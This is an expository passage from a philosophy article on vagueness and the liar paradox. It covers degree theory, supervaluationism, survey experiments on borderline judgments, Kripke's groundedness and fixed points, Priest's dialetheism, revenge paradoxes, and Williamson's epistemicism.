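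The philosopher Brian Weatherson objected that this explains the appeal of only one version of the premise. The premise can also be written as "It is false that a man with n hairs is bald and a man with n + 1 hairs is not". By the rules above, this version can have a value of only about 0.5, but Weatherson found it *more* convincing than the conditional. Serchuk and colleagues asked 243 students which wordings best expressed the vagueness of "heap" or "rich". As degree theorists would hope, 63% preferred the conditional to the "it is false that" version. But 67% preferred the "it is false that" version to "Either a man with n hairs is not bald or a man with n + 1 hairs is" (adapted here to baldness). These two always have the same value under the rules, so degrees of truth can't be all that makes a premise persuasive.

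The most common objection to degree theory is that it makes some flat contradictions partly true, when they should be completely false. Edgington raises a similar problem without using a contradiction. Suppose Tom has slightly less hair than his neighbour Sam, so that "Tom is bald" has the value 0.5 and "Sam is bald" has 0.4. "Sam is bald and Tom is not" then gets the lower of 0.4 and 0.5, which is 0.4. But Sam has more hair, so it should be impossible for him to be bald when Tom isn't. The problem arises because the rule for "and" uses only the two numbers, not how the statements depend on each other. Supervaluationists avoid this result, because no admissible boundary makes Sam bald and Tom not bald.

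Smith replies by separating how true a statement is from how acceptable it is to assert. A contradiction could then be half true but completely unacceptable. He also shows that degree theorists can keep the classical standard of validity by counting an argument as valid if its conclusion has a value of at least 0.5 whenever its premises are above 0.5. Williams admires the construction but finds half-true contradictions implausible. He recommends taking the degrees from precisifications instead. In a simple version, a statement's degree of truth is the share of precisifications on which it is true. In the example with three boundaries, "Tom is bald" would then get 1/3, and "Tom is bald and not bald" would get 0. This seems to solve Edgington's problem, but it brings back the supervaluationists' difficulty, since "some number is the last bald one" would get 1.

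### Borderline cases of "borderline"

With the three boundaries used above, a man with 5,999 hairs is bald and a man with 6,000 is a borderline case. A theory meant to avoid a sharp line between bald and not bald now has one between bald and borderline. Degree theory has the same problem at 5,000 hairs, where complete truth ends, and at every lower degree of truth. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury complained that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it".

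The word "borderline" is itself vague and has its own borderline cases, which philosophers call *higher-order vagueness*. For example, twilight is a borderline case between day and night, but neither twilight nor night begins at a clear moment. Adding a category for borderline cases of "borderline" only creates new vague boundaries, which would need categories of their own.

One response is to let "admissible" be vague as well. Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, describe how this would work. A man with 6,100 hairs counts as bald if the boundary is 8,000 or 10,000 hairs, but not if it is 6,000. He is a borderline case if 6,000 is an admissible boundary, and bald if it isn't. If it is unclear whether 6,000 is admissible, it is also unclear whether he is a borderline case. The same question can arise about "admissible" at each higher level, without end.

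Smith gives a different answer on behalf of degree theory. He holds that many assignments of degrees are equally acceptable, so there is no fact about exactly where complete truth ends. He considers this a kind of unsettledness in language separate from vagueness.

Some philosophers think higher-order vagueness is an illusion. Diana Raffman points out that people don't talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders of higher-order vagueness reply that people rarely repeat words like "know" within a sentence either, although "she knows that he knows that she knows" makes sense. Philosophers even disagree about whether speakers have to recognise borderline cases at all. Raffman reports that a minority of fluent speakers will draw a sharp line between yellow and orange. But a pupil who thought that "noonish" meant "within ten minutes of noon" would not have learned the word.

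A form with boxes for "bald", "not bald" and "borderline" has two unclear boundaries, while a form with only the first two boxes has one. The three-box form can still be useful, because someone can confidently put a man in the middle of the range in the "borderline" box. But no theory of truth specifies exactly when the person filling in the form should stop ticking "bald". Burnett and Sutton point out that even if truth decreases perfectly smoothly, a speaker has to stop using the word somewhere, and any stopping point looks arbitrary.

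### How people judge borderline cases

Bonini, Osherson and colleagues (1999), in *On the Psychology of Vague Predicates*, ran one of the first experiments on these theories, with students at Italian universities. Some students gave the smallest height at which it is true to say that a man is tall, and others gave the greatest height at which it is false. In one study the averages were 179.6 cm and 164.1 cm, which left a gap of about 15 cm where neither group applied its label. "Old" had a similar gap, from 62 to 77 years.

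Bonini and colleagues argued that this gap comes from ignorance, although it looks like support for theories on which borderline statements are neither true nor false. They proposed that people treat "tall" as having a sharp boundary whose location they don't know. People would rather fail to apply a word than apply it wrongly, so both groups chose heights well away from where the boundary might be. To test this, the experimenters asked other students about a boundary that was supposed to be sharp but unknown, the average height of 30-year-old Italian men. The answers again left a gap, between 150.5 cm and 171.5 cm.

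Serchuk and colleagues found a flaw in the experiment's wording. Students had to fill in a height at or above which any man can truly be called tall, but someone who thinks tallness starts at 170 cm can truthfully write 180 or even 200. Serchuk and colleagues repeated the experiment in Canada with both the original wording and a clearer question.

| Study | Smallest height for "tall" to be true | Greatest height for "tall" to be false |
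|---|---|---|
| Bonini and colleagues | 179.6 cm | 164.1 cm |
| Serchuk and colleagues, original wording | 182.5 cm | 177.3 cm |
| Serchuk and colleagues, clearer wording | 166.9 cm | 173.5 cm |

With the clearer wording, the gap became an overlap. Serchuk and colleagues don't treat this as support for theories on which borderline statements are both true and false. Both wordings require an exact boundary, which many theorists think doesn't exist, and some students left the question blank or wrote that it was absurd. The answers also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 68 cm in one group. The comparison with average height is unreliable too, because people often use "average height" loosely to mean neither tall nor short.

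Alxatib and Pelletier avoided asking for a boundary. They showed 76 students at a Canadian university a picture of five men in a police line-up, with heights from 5′4″ to 6′6″. For each man, the students marked four statements "true", "false" or "can't tell". These were the answers for the man of 5′11″:

| Statement | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
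| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

If "tall" worked classically, everyone who called "he is not tall" false should have called "he is tall" true. But 67.1% called the first statement false, and only 46.1% called the second true. Alxatib and Pelletier took this as evidence for a gap, since people were readier to deny a statement than to assert its opposite. The results are hard for the ignorance theory to explain, because people who thought there was a hidden fact and wanted to avoid mistakes could have ticked "can't tell", and few did. Such people should also have rejected "tall and not tall", but more students accepted it than rejected it.

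But supervaluationism on its own makes "tall and not tall" false. Alxatib and Pelletier therefore suggest that "tall" has a strict reading (tall on every precisification) and a loose one (tall on at least one). Listeners normally choose the strict reading because it is more informative. They switch to the loose reading for "tall and not tall" because the strict one would make it trivially false. This explains why some students rejected "tall" and "not tall" separately but accepted them together. However, these students made up only 32% of those who accepted "tall and not tall", while 56% called one part true and the other false.

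The results don't fit a simple degree theory either. If the share of people who accept a statement tracked its degree of truth, "tall and not tall" could never be accepted more often than "not tall", but 44.7% of people accepted the first and 25.0% the second. Other researchers explain the figures by how people make judgments. The philosopher Paul Égré models people as comparing a slightly noisy impression of each height with a personal standard that can shift.

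In *Contradictions at the borders*, Ripley (2011) measured how strongly people agree with such sentences. He showed 149 students at the University of North Carolina seven pairs of a circle and a square, which ranged from far apart to touching. Each student rated one of four sentences for all seven pairs, on a scale from 1 ("disagree") to 7 ("agree"). One of the sentences was "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square". The students could see how far apart the shapes were, so they didn't lack that information.

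Agreement was highest in the middle of the series, where the average rating peaked at 4.1. That average is misleading, because students disagreed about *which* pair was the best borderline case. Students' highest ratings averaged 5.3, and more than half of the students gave a 6 or 7 at some point. Only 14 of the 149 gave a rating of 1 throughout, as you would expect from someone who thinks that contradictions are never even slightly true. The 4.1 peak is therefore weaker support for a degree theory than it appears, although the theory does predict a peak at 4, the midpoint of the scale, because it holds that contradictions can be at most half true. A degree theorist could say that people also use "agree" for half-truths, but would then need a scale that does measure degrees of truth.

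Ripley considers two explanations the most plausible. According to the first, people shift their standard for "near" partway through the sentence, so they never accept a real contradiction. In "Mona sees you, and Louie sees you", each "you" can refer to a different person. If the standard for "near" shifted in the same way, from one occurrence of the word to the next, agreement should have dropped for "The circle both is and isn't near the square", where "near" occurs only once. It didn't, so the standard would have to shift while the reader was checking the two halves.

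The other explanation is *dialetheism*, the view that some contradictions are true. A dialetheist would say the students agreed because the circle really was both near the square and not near it, but has to explain why they didn't agree more strongly. Ripley, who defends a view of this kind, suggests that Western students may have learned to avoid contradicting themselves. He cites a study in which Chinese participants were much more willing than Canadians to accept "It's raining and it's not raining" in a borderline case, but acknowledges that the difference could equally come from a norm in China in favour of contradictions. It would also be difficult to tell dialetheism apart from his first explanation, because a reader's standard could shift without any visible change.

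## Self-reference and contradictory premises

Stipulating what "near" means can settle whether a borderline circle is near a square, but no stipulation can settle whether the liar sentence, "This sentence is false", is true. The liar sentence leads to a contradiction through principles of truth and logic that nearly everyone uses, and writing out the full argument shows which ones.

### Deriving the contradiction

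The main principle is the *truth schema*. The logician Tarski (1944) held in *The Semantic Conception of Truth* that an adequate definition of truth must imply every sentence of this form: "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. The quotation marks on the left make a name for the sentence, and the same words on the right are about snow.

Now let L be a name for the sentence "L is false".

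1. L is the sentence "L is false". (By the choice of name)
2. The sentence "L is false" is true if and only if L is false. (Truth schema)
3. L is true if and only if L is false. (From 1 and 2, using the shorter name)
4. L is either true or false. (Bivalence)
5. If L is true, then it is also false, so it is both. (From 3)
6. If L is false, then it is also true, so it is both. (From 3)
7. L is both true and false. (From 4, 5 and 6)

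The liar sentence, "This sentence is false", appears to be both true and false. Classical logic doesn't allow this, so at least one assumption behind the argument must be given up. The argument assumes that the language can name its own sentences and call them true or false, that the truth schema holds for all of them, and that classical logic is correct. Tarski concluded that a language is inconsistent if it has names for its own sentences, contains its own word "true", used in the ordinary way, and obeys the ordinary laws of logic.

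It is hard to deny that L exists. Caie (2011), in *Paradox and Belief*, lists eight ways to block a similar argument and finds this one unattractive, because "this sentence" seems able to refer to the sentence it is part of. Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, gives the name "Jack" to the sentence "Jack is short". People can name a string of words whatever they like, and the result here is meaningful and true. A ban on self-reference would therefore remove harmless sentences. If it covered only sentences that mention themselves, it would also miss some harmful ones. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Max says that Agnes's claim is true, while Agnes says that Max's claim is not true. Neither mentions their own claim, but together the two claims produce the same contradiction.

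### Two consistent answers, or just one

The *truth-teller* is the sentence "This sentence is true". If it is true, it describes itself correctly, and if it is false, it describes itself incorrectly. Either value is therefore consistent, and nothing determines which one it has. The truth-teller isn't a paradox like the liar, which has no consistent value, but it is just as hard to decide whether it is true.

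Some circular statements have exactly one consistent answer. Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, a study of how language models handle such circles, gives this example with three speakers:

- A: "What B says is true."
- B: "What C says is false."
- C: "What A says is false and what B says is true."

If A's statement is true, then B's is true and C's is false. This is consistent, because C wrongly called A's statement false. If A's statement is false, then B's is false too, so C's must be true. But C's statement can be true only if B's is, which is a contradiction. So the only consistent answer is that A's and B's statements are true and C's is false.

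Singh and Parmar (2025) remark in *From Liar Paradox to Incongruent Sets* that circular definitions are always inconsistent in classical logic. These three statements are a counterexample, and so is Kripke's single sentence "Either this sentence or its negation is true". It can be true, but it can't be false, because then its negation would be true, which would make the whole sentence true.

### Settling sentences in rounds

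Kripke proposed a way to work out which sentences get their truth values from facts that have nothing to do with truth. He imagines explaining "true" to someone who doesn't know the word. She learns that she may call a sentence true exactly when she may assert it. She can already assert "snow is white", so she can call that sentence true. She can then call "'Snow is white' is true" true, and so on.

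The formal version starts with every sentence undecided and goes through them in rounds, using the values from the round before. It needs rules for sentences with undecided parts, and Kripke mainly uses the *strong Kleene* tables, named after the logician Stephen Kleene. "Not A" is undecided if A is. These are the other new cases:

| A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Undecided | Undecided | True |
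| False | Undecided | False | Undecided |
| Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

The rules give a statement a value only when its undecided part can't affect the result. "Snow is white or L is true" is true however L is decided. If 0.5 stands for "undecided", these rules match the ones that degree theorists use for "and", "or" and "not". But degree theorists treat 0.5 as a degree of truth, whereas Kripke insists that "undecided" marks the lack of a truth value rather than a third one.

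Because of this caution, later rounds can add values but never reverse them. Eventually a round adds nothing and the process stops, though in a language with infinitely many sentences this may happen only after infinitely many rounds.

One of Kripke's examples comes from the Watergate scandal. Suppose President Richard Nixon and his former lawyer John Dean each made one ordinary statement about Watergate, and that Dean's was true and Nixon's was false. Each then says that everything the other says about Watergate is false.

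| Statement | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's ordinary statement | Undecided | True | True | True |
| Nixon's ordinary statement | Undecided | False | False | False |
| Nixon: "Everything Dean says about Watergate is false" | Undecided | Undecided | False | False |
| Dean: "Everything Nixon says about Watergate is false" | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | True |

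Dean's ordinary statement is enough to refute Nixon's sweeping one in round 2, while Dean's sweeping statement is still undecided. Everything else Nixon has said is also false, so by round 3 Dean's sweeping statement is true. The ordinary facts settle both sweeping statements, even though the two refer to each other.

In the three-speaker circle, A's statement stays undecided until B's has a value, B's until C's has one, and C's until A's or B's has one. No statement gets a value in round 1, so none gets one in later rounds. The method therefore misses the one consistent answer, which a search through the cases found.

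Guessing and rechecking doesn't help much either. Suppose someone guesses a value for each of the three statements, works out what each should be if the other guesses are right, and repeats. If she starts with false, true, false for A, B and C, she next gets true, true, true, then true, false, false, and then her original guess again. Of the eight possible starting guesses, only the correct one stays the same, and the other seven all end up in this loop. For the liar, no guess stays the same, since "true" leads to "false" and "false" leads to "true".

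### Self-reference, groundedness and paradox

Kripke calls a sentence *grounded* if it gets a value when the process starts with everything undecided. The process can also start from a guess, and an assignment of values that survives another round unchanged is a *fixed point*. Kripke calls a sentence *paradoxical* if it has no truth value in any fixed point. The logician Melvin Fitting notes that the liar has no value in any of them, while the truth-teller is true in some, false in some and valueless in others. The three-speaker circle is ungrounded, but it is not paradoxical because there is a fixed point in which all three statements have values.

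| Example | Does it refer to itself, directly or in a circle? | Is it grounded? | Consistent ways to assign true and false |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jack is short", where Jack is that sentence | Yes | Yes | One |
| Nixon and Dean | Yes | Yes | One |
| The three-speaker circle | Yes | No | One |
| The truth-teller | Yes | No | Two |
| An endless queue in which each person says the next one is telling the truth | No | No | Two |
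| The liar | Yes | No | None |

Self-reference, ungroundedness and paradox are therefore three different properties. Every paradoxical sentence is ungrounded, since a grounded sentence has the same value in every fixed point, but no other implication among the three holds in general. Treating a failure to settle as proof of a contradiction gives the wrong answer for the three-speaker circle.

A sentence's wording often doesn't show which of these properties it has. Suppose Jones says only one thing about Watergate, that most of Nixon's statements about it are false. Nixon has said, "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true," and his other statements about Watergate are evenly split between true and false. If Jones is right, Nixon's statement about Jones must be false, which makes Jones wrong. If Jones is wrong, Nixon's statement about Jones must be true, which makes Jones right. Jones's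 statement is ordinary, and only the facts about Nixon make it paradoxical. Kripke concludes that no test of grammar or meaning could filter out the bad sentences in advance.

Groundedness may be too strict a requirement for truth. Yablo (2015), in *Knights, Knaves, Truth, Truthfulness, Grounding, Tethering, Aboutness, and Paradox*, discusses a story in which Bertrand Russell asked the philosopher G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth, and Moore said no. If everything else Moore ever said was true, that reply was paradoxical, and it seems he should have said yes. But "Everything I say is true" includes itself, so on Kripke's method it would stay undecided even for a perfectly honest speaker. Yablo would relax the requirement so that each step in evaluating a sentence needs only *some* route back to ordinary facts, with extra conditions to keep out paradoxes. "Everything I say is true"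 has such a route through Moore's other statements, but the truth-teller leads only to itself.

Yablo devised a paradox with no obvious self-reference. In an endless queue, each person says that everyone further back is saying something untrue. If the first person is right, then so is the second, because everyone behind the second person is also behind the first. But the first person said that the second was wrong. So the first person can't be right, and the same argument applies to everyone in the queue. Then everyone behind the first person is wrong, which makes the first person right after all. Philosophers still disagree about whether the paradox contains a hidden circularity.

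### When records conflict

Premises can contradict each other without self-reference. Suppose one record gives the barber's year of birth as 1961 and another gives it as 1964. Either could be true, but not both. Singh and Parmar call such a set of statements "incongruent". Larger incongruent sets can be harder to spot. If three records state that Ana is older than Ben, that Ben is older than Cal, and that Cal is older than Ana, any two are consistent, but all three together are not.

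When premises contradict each other, like those about Tom's brother Jim, evidence can show which are false. A birth certificate might confirm 1961 or show that both records are wrong. The false premise might also be unstated, such as the assumption that both records are about the same man. In the liar paradox, however, removing the contradiction means giving up a general principle about truth, logic or language.

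In the meantime, someone who trusts that one of the records is right can withdraw both and keep the weaker claim that the barber was born in 1961 or 1964. She is then merely ignorant of the year. This is usually better than choosing a record at random, which also restores consistency but may leave a false statement in the file.

Leaving both records in place is risky because of a classical rule called *explosion*, by which a contradiction entails every statement whatsoever. The proof takes two steps:

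1. The barber was born in 1961. (First record)
2. The barber was not born in 1961. (From the second record)
3. The barber was born in 1961 or he is allergic to penicillin. (From 1, since an "or" statement needs only one true half)
4. The barber is allergic to penicillin. (From 3, since 2 rules out the other half)

The records contain nothing about allergies. The same steps would also prove that he is *not* allergic to penicillin, or that Tom has a million hairs. In classical logic, an argument is valid if its premises can't all be true while its conclusion is false. Contradictory premises can't all be true, so any conclusion follows from them.

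A program that only looks up stored entries avoids this problem because it never takes steps 3 and 4. If a program draws classical conclusions from its entries, one mistake about a birthday could in principle corrupt its answers on every other subject. In practice, the program might search for proofs only briefly, in which case the bad conclusions would turn up in only some answers, which could make the fault harder to find. The philosopher Nuel Belnap designed a logic for computers with conflicting information in which a contradiction doesn't imply every other statement.

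Explosion is also a reason to take the liar seriously, because it lets classical logic prove anything from line 7 of the liar argument. Tarski warned against treating such arguments as jokes, since they force people who accept ordinary assumptions to assert something false.

### Tarski's levels

Tarski thought that changing the laws of logic would be too drastic, so he gave up the assumption that a language can contain its own word for truth. On his approach, a basic language has sentences such as "snow is white" but no word for "true". A richer language has the word "true₁", which applies only to sentences of the basic language. A third language has "true₂", which applies to sentences of the second, and so on. The liar paradox can't arise, because no language in the series has a word for truth that applies to its own sentences.

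This works well for the formal languages of mathematics, which were Tarski's main concern. One objection to it as an account of English is that English seems to have only one word "true". A defender can reply that context supplies a level each time someone uses the word. Kripke answers that speakers often have no way of knowing which level they need. To reject everything Nixon says, Dean has to speak from a higher level than all of Nixon's statements, some of which may be about the truth of what other people said. If Nixon also wants to reject everything Dean says, he has to speak from a higher level than Dean. They can't both do this, yet both of their statements have a clear truth value in the table above.

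### Kripke's gaps

Kripke lets "true" apply to sentences of its own language but leaves some of them undecided, with no truth value. L is one of these *gaps*, so line 4 of the liar argument doesn't hold. The truth schema still holds in the sense that a sentence and the claim that it is true always have the same status, whether true, false or undecided.

Under this approach, some sentences that ordinary logic counts as true are undecided. "L is true or L is not true" is undecided because both halves are. "If L is true, then L is true" is also undecided if "if A then B" is read as "not A, or B". Kripke points out that other rules for gaps are possible. He could call a sentence true if it is true on every way of filling the gaps, as supervaluationists do for vague words. Both of those sentences would then be true, though L would still have no value.

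The main objection to Kripke's solution is that speakers of his language can't state it in that language. He holds that the liar sentence, L, isn't true because no round of his construction makes it true. But in the language, "L is true" is undecided, so "L is not true" is undecided too. Kripke accepts that he has to describe the liar's status in a richer language, and writes that the "ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" remains.

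### Priest's gluts

The philosopher Graham Priest accepts the liar argument all the way to line 7. On his view the liar is a *glut*, a sentence that is both true and false, and explosion is the rule that has to go. Priest (1979), in *The logic of paradox*, popularised a logic of this kind, which Florencio Asenjo had first put forward in 1966, according to Beall, Glanzberg and colleagues (2026), in *Notes to Liar Paradox*. (Priest has since argued that the sorites and the liar share a single structure.)

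In this logic, the proof of explosion fails at its last step. Suppose "the barber was born in 1961" were both true and false. Then "he was born in 1961 or he is allergic to penicillin" would be true because its first half is, and "he was not born in 1961" would also be true, but the allergy claim could still be false. So the step from "A or B" and "not A" to B is invalid, although people rely on it all the time. A defender can say that the step remains safe on subjects where no statement is both true and false, presumably including birth years, but a reasoner then needs some way to identify those subjects.

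The most common worry is about what it means to disagree. If a sentence can be both true and false, calling it true doesn't rule out that it is also false. On a related point, Timothy Smiley argues in *Can Contradictions Be True?*, his debate with Priest, that a logic's tolerance of "A" and "not A" together is significant only if its "not" really expresses negation.

Rejecting explosion also doesn't resolve every paradox related to the liar. Let K be the sentence "If K is true, then Tom is bald". Suppose K is true. Then what K says holds, so if K is true, Tom is bald. Since we are supposing that K is true, Tom is bald. This shows that if K is true, then Tom is bald. That is exactly what K says, so K is true, and therefore Tom is bald. This is Curry's paradox, and it reaches an arbitrary conclusion without using explosion or the word "not". Priest needs a separate solution for it, such as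 restrictions on how "if" works.

### Revenge

It seems natural to treat "This sentence is false" as a gap, meaning that it is neither true nor false. This works much less well for "This sentence is not true". If that sentence is neither true nor false, then it is not true. But that is what the sentence states, so it is true after all. Philosophers use the term *revenge* for building a new paradox out of the idea that was meant to solve the old one.

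Kripke's language avoids the contradiction because nobody can assert in it that the liar sentence isn't true. He also considers a modified version, in which "true" is false of every sentence that the original leaves neither true nor false. Speakers can then correctly say that the liar sentence isn't true, but in doing so they assert the liar sentence itself. The truth schema fails for this sentence because they must assert it while denying that it is true.

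The philosopher Hartry Field tries to keep the gaps and make it possible to talk about them by adding the word "determinately", so that speakers can say that the liar isn't determinately true. But "This sentence is not determinately true" causes a new problem, and Field responds with an infinite series of ever stronger versions of "determinately". Tarski's approach has a similar problem. If his levels are real, it seems that someone could say "This sentence is not true at any level", so his followers have to explain why nobody can form a word that means "true at some level".

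Priest can accept that "This sentence is not true" is both true and not true, since he already holds that some contradictions are true. A critic can challenge him with "This sentence is false and *only* false". He can say that this sentence is also both true and false, but then "only false" no longer rules out being true, which was the point of adding "only".

Contextualists, among them Charles Parsons and Tyler Burge, start from revenge. They think the range of "true" widens partway through the reasoning, much as "everyone" covers different people in different conversations. On their view, the sentence isn't true in the narrow sense used at the start, and saying so is true in the wider sense. That would explain why both steps seem correct. Such a shift would avoid the paradox, but that doesn't show that the English word "true" shifts in this way. Contextualists also have to limit talk about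 "all contexts", because otherwise "This sentence is not true in any context" would bring the contradiction back.

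## Whether vagueness is really ignorance, or really paradox

Ignorance, vagueness and paradox are three separate conditions only if vagueness is neither a kind of ignorance nor a kind of paradox. Epistemicists hold that vagueness is a kind of ignorance, and Priest holds that the sorites and the liar are the same kind of paradox.

### Williamson's case for a hidden boundary

The philosopher Timothy Williamson gave the best-known defence of epistemicism in his 1994 book *Vagueness*. He begins by arguing that nobody can consistently call a borderline statement neither true nor false. Suppose someone does so for "Tom is bald":

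1. "Tom is bald" is neither true nor false. (Supposition)
2. "Tom is bald" is true if and only if Tom is bald, and false if and only if Tom is not bald. (Truth schema)
3. Tom is not bald. (From 1 and 2, since "Tom is bald" isn't true)
4. It is not the case that Tom is not bald. (From 1 and 2, since "Tom is bald" isn't false)

Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other, so Williamson concludes that "Tom is bald" is either true or false. The same reasoning applies to a man with any other number of hairs. There must therefore be a largest number of hairs a man can have and still be bald.

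The rest of the case explains why nobody knows that number. Domosławski (2022), in *Shifty Semantics and Slippery Slopes*, lists the premises, which come to this:

- What "bald" means depends on how people use it.
- People could easily have used it slightly differently.
- A slight difference in use could have moved the boundary slightly.
- Nobody would have noticed.
- A belief is knowledge only if it couldn't easily have been false.

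If all of this is right, someone who calls a borderline man bald may be correct, but only by luck.

### Margins for error

Philosophers call the last premise the *safety* condition, and it is plausible in ordinary cases. Suppose a spectator at the soldiers' parade can judge heights by eye to within 5 cm. She correctly believes that a passing soldier, who is 172 cm tall, is over 170 cm. But she could easily have believed the same of a man who was 168 cm, so she doesn't know it. She can know that a soldier is over 170 cm only if he is about 175 cm or taller, so her margin for error is 5 cm.

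Williamson thinks knowing what a word applies to requires a margin too. Suppose "tall" in fact applies to men of 180 cm and over, but small differences in how people talk could easily have put the boundary anywhere from 177 to 183 cm. Now someone measures the soldiers exactly.

| Height | Is he tall? | Would "tall" apply to him if the boundary were elsewhere between 177 and 183 cm? | Can anyone know whether he is tall? |
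|---|---|---|---|
| 175 cm | No | Never | Yes |
| 178 cm | No | In some cases | No |
| 180 cm | Yes | In some cases | No |
| 182 cm | Yes | In some cases | No |
| 185 cm | Yes | Always | Yes |

Every height from 177 to 182 cm falls in the unknowable range, and more accurate measurement won't narrow that range, because these heights are already exact. If the soldiers line up by height, each 1 cm taller than the last, no soldier whom people can know to be tall stands next to one they can know is not tall. This would explain why nobody can find the boundary, and perhaps why it seems not to exist.

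The two margins aren't quite alike. The spectator could easily have been wrong about the soldier's height. The measured soldiers' heights are not in doubt, and given what "tall" means, a man of 182 cm couldn't have failed to be tall. But a speaker could easily have used the word wrongly. If the boundary had been at 183 cm, the speaker would still have said "He is tall", and the sentence would have been false. Williamson has to assume that this possible mistake, made with a word that meant something slightly different, prevents the speaker from knowing that the man is tall.

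Ray (2004), in *Williamson's master argument on vagueness*, argues that the argument doesn't explain our ignorance and relies on a controversial assumption that Williamson never justifies. Domosławski discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Adam Sennet, who argues that an omniscient speaker could keep the meaning of "rich" from shifting so easily, and that the word would still be vague. If Sennet is right, shifting meanings can't be what makes a word vague.

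### Ways out of the contradiction

Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, notes that Williamson relies heavily on the short argument from the truth schema. Wright adds that if a borderline case of "red" is by definition something that neither "That is red" nor "That is not red" truly describes, the argument would prove that there are no borderline cases, and so that no concept is vague. Epistemicists can avoid that result by defining borderline cases as ones where people can't know which description is true.

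The argument only works against people who *assert* that "Tom is bald" is neither true nor false. Field doesn't assert this. He doesn't accept "Tom is bald or not bald", so he neither affirms nor denies that "Tom is bald" is true or false. Standard supervaluationists do assert line 1, but they reject the truth schema in line 2. On their view, "Tom is bald" is not true because it is false on some precisifications, and it doesn't follow that Tom is not bald.

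Each of these replies gives up something, and Williamson thinks every reply must. Iacona reports in *Saying More (or Less) Than One Thing* that Williamson concludes that classical logic fails, the truth schema fails, or vagueness is a matter of knowledge. Iacona believes there is a plausible fourth option. *Supervaluationism without Gaps* (2013) also defends a fourth option, a version of supervaluationism that keeps both classical logic and the truth schema and has no truth-value gaps. Williamson had considered such a version and thought it would collapse into his own view.

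Rumfitt objects to a different argument for bivalence, which goes back to Aristotle. Either Tom is bald or he isn't. If he is, "Tom is bald" is true, and if he isn't, "Tom is bald" is false, so the statement is either true or false. The final step uses *proof by cases*, the rule that whatever follows from each of two alternatives also follows from "one or the other". Rumfitt denies that this rule holds for vague statements and draws on quantum logic for an alternative.

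Epistemicists think such changes give up too much, since mathematicians have had great success with classical logic. Domosławski reports the supervaluationists' answer that mathematicians use precise terms, for which all the classical rules still hold. Epistemicists can reply that people also apply mathematics to things they describe in vague words.

The liar paradox makes it harder for epistemicists to rely on the truth schema. Because they keep classical logic, they must restrict the schema to avoid contradiction. They could restrict it to sentences that express a thought, as Rumfitt suggests, and say that the liar sentence expresses none. "Tom is bald" presumably does express a thought, so line 2 would still hold. But they would then have to explain why the liar sentence, which seems easy to understand, doesn't express a thought.

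### What could fix the boundary?

Many people can't believe that the way English speakers talk sets the boundary of "bald" at a particular number of hairs. MacFarlane (2020), in *Indeterminacy as Indecision*, compares "tall" with "at least as tall as the Empire State Building". Someone can understand the longer phrase without knowing the building's height in metres, and the building explains where the boundary falls. Nothing comparable explains the boundary of "tall", and MacFarlane says that epistemicists "tend to just shrug" when asked for an explanation. They hold that the way people use the word somehow settles the boundary, and that there is no reason to expect people to see how.

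Domosławski gives the epistemicist a better answer. Supervaluationists say that use picks out a *collection* of admissible boundaries instead of a single one. But use must then separate the admissible boundaries from the rest, and it is no easier to see how it does that than how it could pick out a single boundary. This answer works against anyone who thinks the collection is sharp, but less well against those who say that "admissible" is also vague.

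Ties are another difficulty. Suppose that the way people use the words favours "bald" and "not bald" equally for a man with 8,000 hairs. Williamson suggests that falsehood is the default, so "he is bald" would be false. This default doesn't obviously help with names. People's use of "Kilimanjaro" might fit two masses of rock equally well, one with a boulder at the foot of the mountain and one without it. If the name refers to exactly one of them, it is hard to say what breaks the tie.

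### Declining to answer without being ignorant

Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, argues that people's reluctance to answer borderline questions has nothing to do with ignorance. He imagines someone who can see that a glass is between 60% and 70% full and wants to help a questioner who can't see it. If the question is "Is the glass at least 65% full?", she should say "I don't know". If the question is "Is the glass pretty full?", that reply would mislead the questioner into thinking she couldn't see the glass very well. "Yes" would make him think it was fuller than it is, and "no" would make him think it was emptier. She would do better to say "around two-thirds full" or "sort of".

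Dorr also describes how such a practice could develop. Two explorers search a jungle for fruit trees and can make only two sounds. A hoot makes the hearer expect more fruit and a yelp makes him expect less, but there is no cut-off between the two, because his credence changes smoothly from each number of fruit to the next. Suppose he can see that his partner has found a tree but can't see how much fruit is on it, so she also has the option of staying silent. If the tree has 65 fruit, a middling number, either sound would make him less confident of the right number, so she says nothing. He comes to expect this, and her silence becomes a sign that the tree has a middling number of fruit. She has good reason not to hoot or yelp even though she can tell exactly how many fruit there are.

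An epistemicist could reply that "hoot" also has a hidden boundary, and that a speaker who doesn't know where it is isn't fully informed. Dorr's story doesn't rule this out, but it explains the silence without mentioning a boundary, which removes one reason to believe there is one.

Dorr's view has an awkward consequence for knowledge. Most philosophers think that nobody can know that a borderline bald man is bald. If they are right, and Tom is such a man, then an onlooker doesn't know that Tom is bald. If Tom *were* bald, she would be ignorant of that fact, and her ignorance would help to explain why she doesn't say "yes". Dorr denies that ignorance explains it, so he would have to say that Tom isn't bald. By the same reasoning, he would also have to deny that Tom isn't bald, which is a contradiction. To avoid it, Dorr holds that it is indeterminate whether the onlooker knows. Asked whether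 she thinks Tom is bald, she might fairly say "I do and I don't". Dorr admits that many people who introspect will feel sure that they have no such belief.

### Vagueness as indecision

In *Vagueness as Indecision*, MacFarlane describes a new worker at an apple-sorting plant. A grid on the conveyor belt could show him each apple's size to the millimetre. When his supervisor says "That's a large one", he learns how big an apple has to be to count as large at the plant, rather than anything about that apple's size. If he accepts what she says, he adopts the same standard.

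On MacFarlane's view, judging that an 84 mm apple is large means *planning* to apply "large" to apples of 84 mm and over. Telling other people that the apple is large proposes the plan to them. Someone who can't say whether another apple is large may know all the facts about it but not have decided where to draw the line. They should then decide, if necessary, rather than inspect the apple again.

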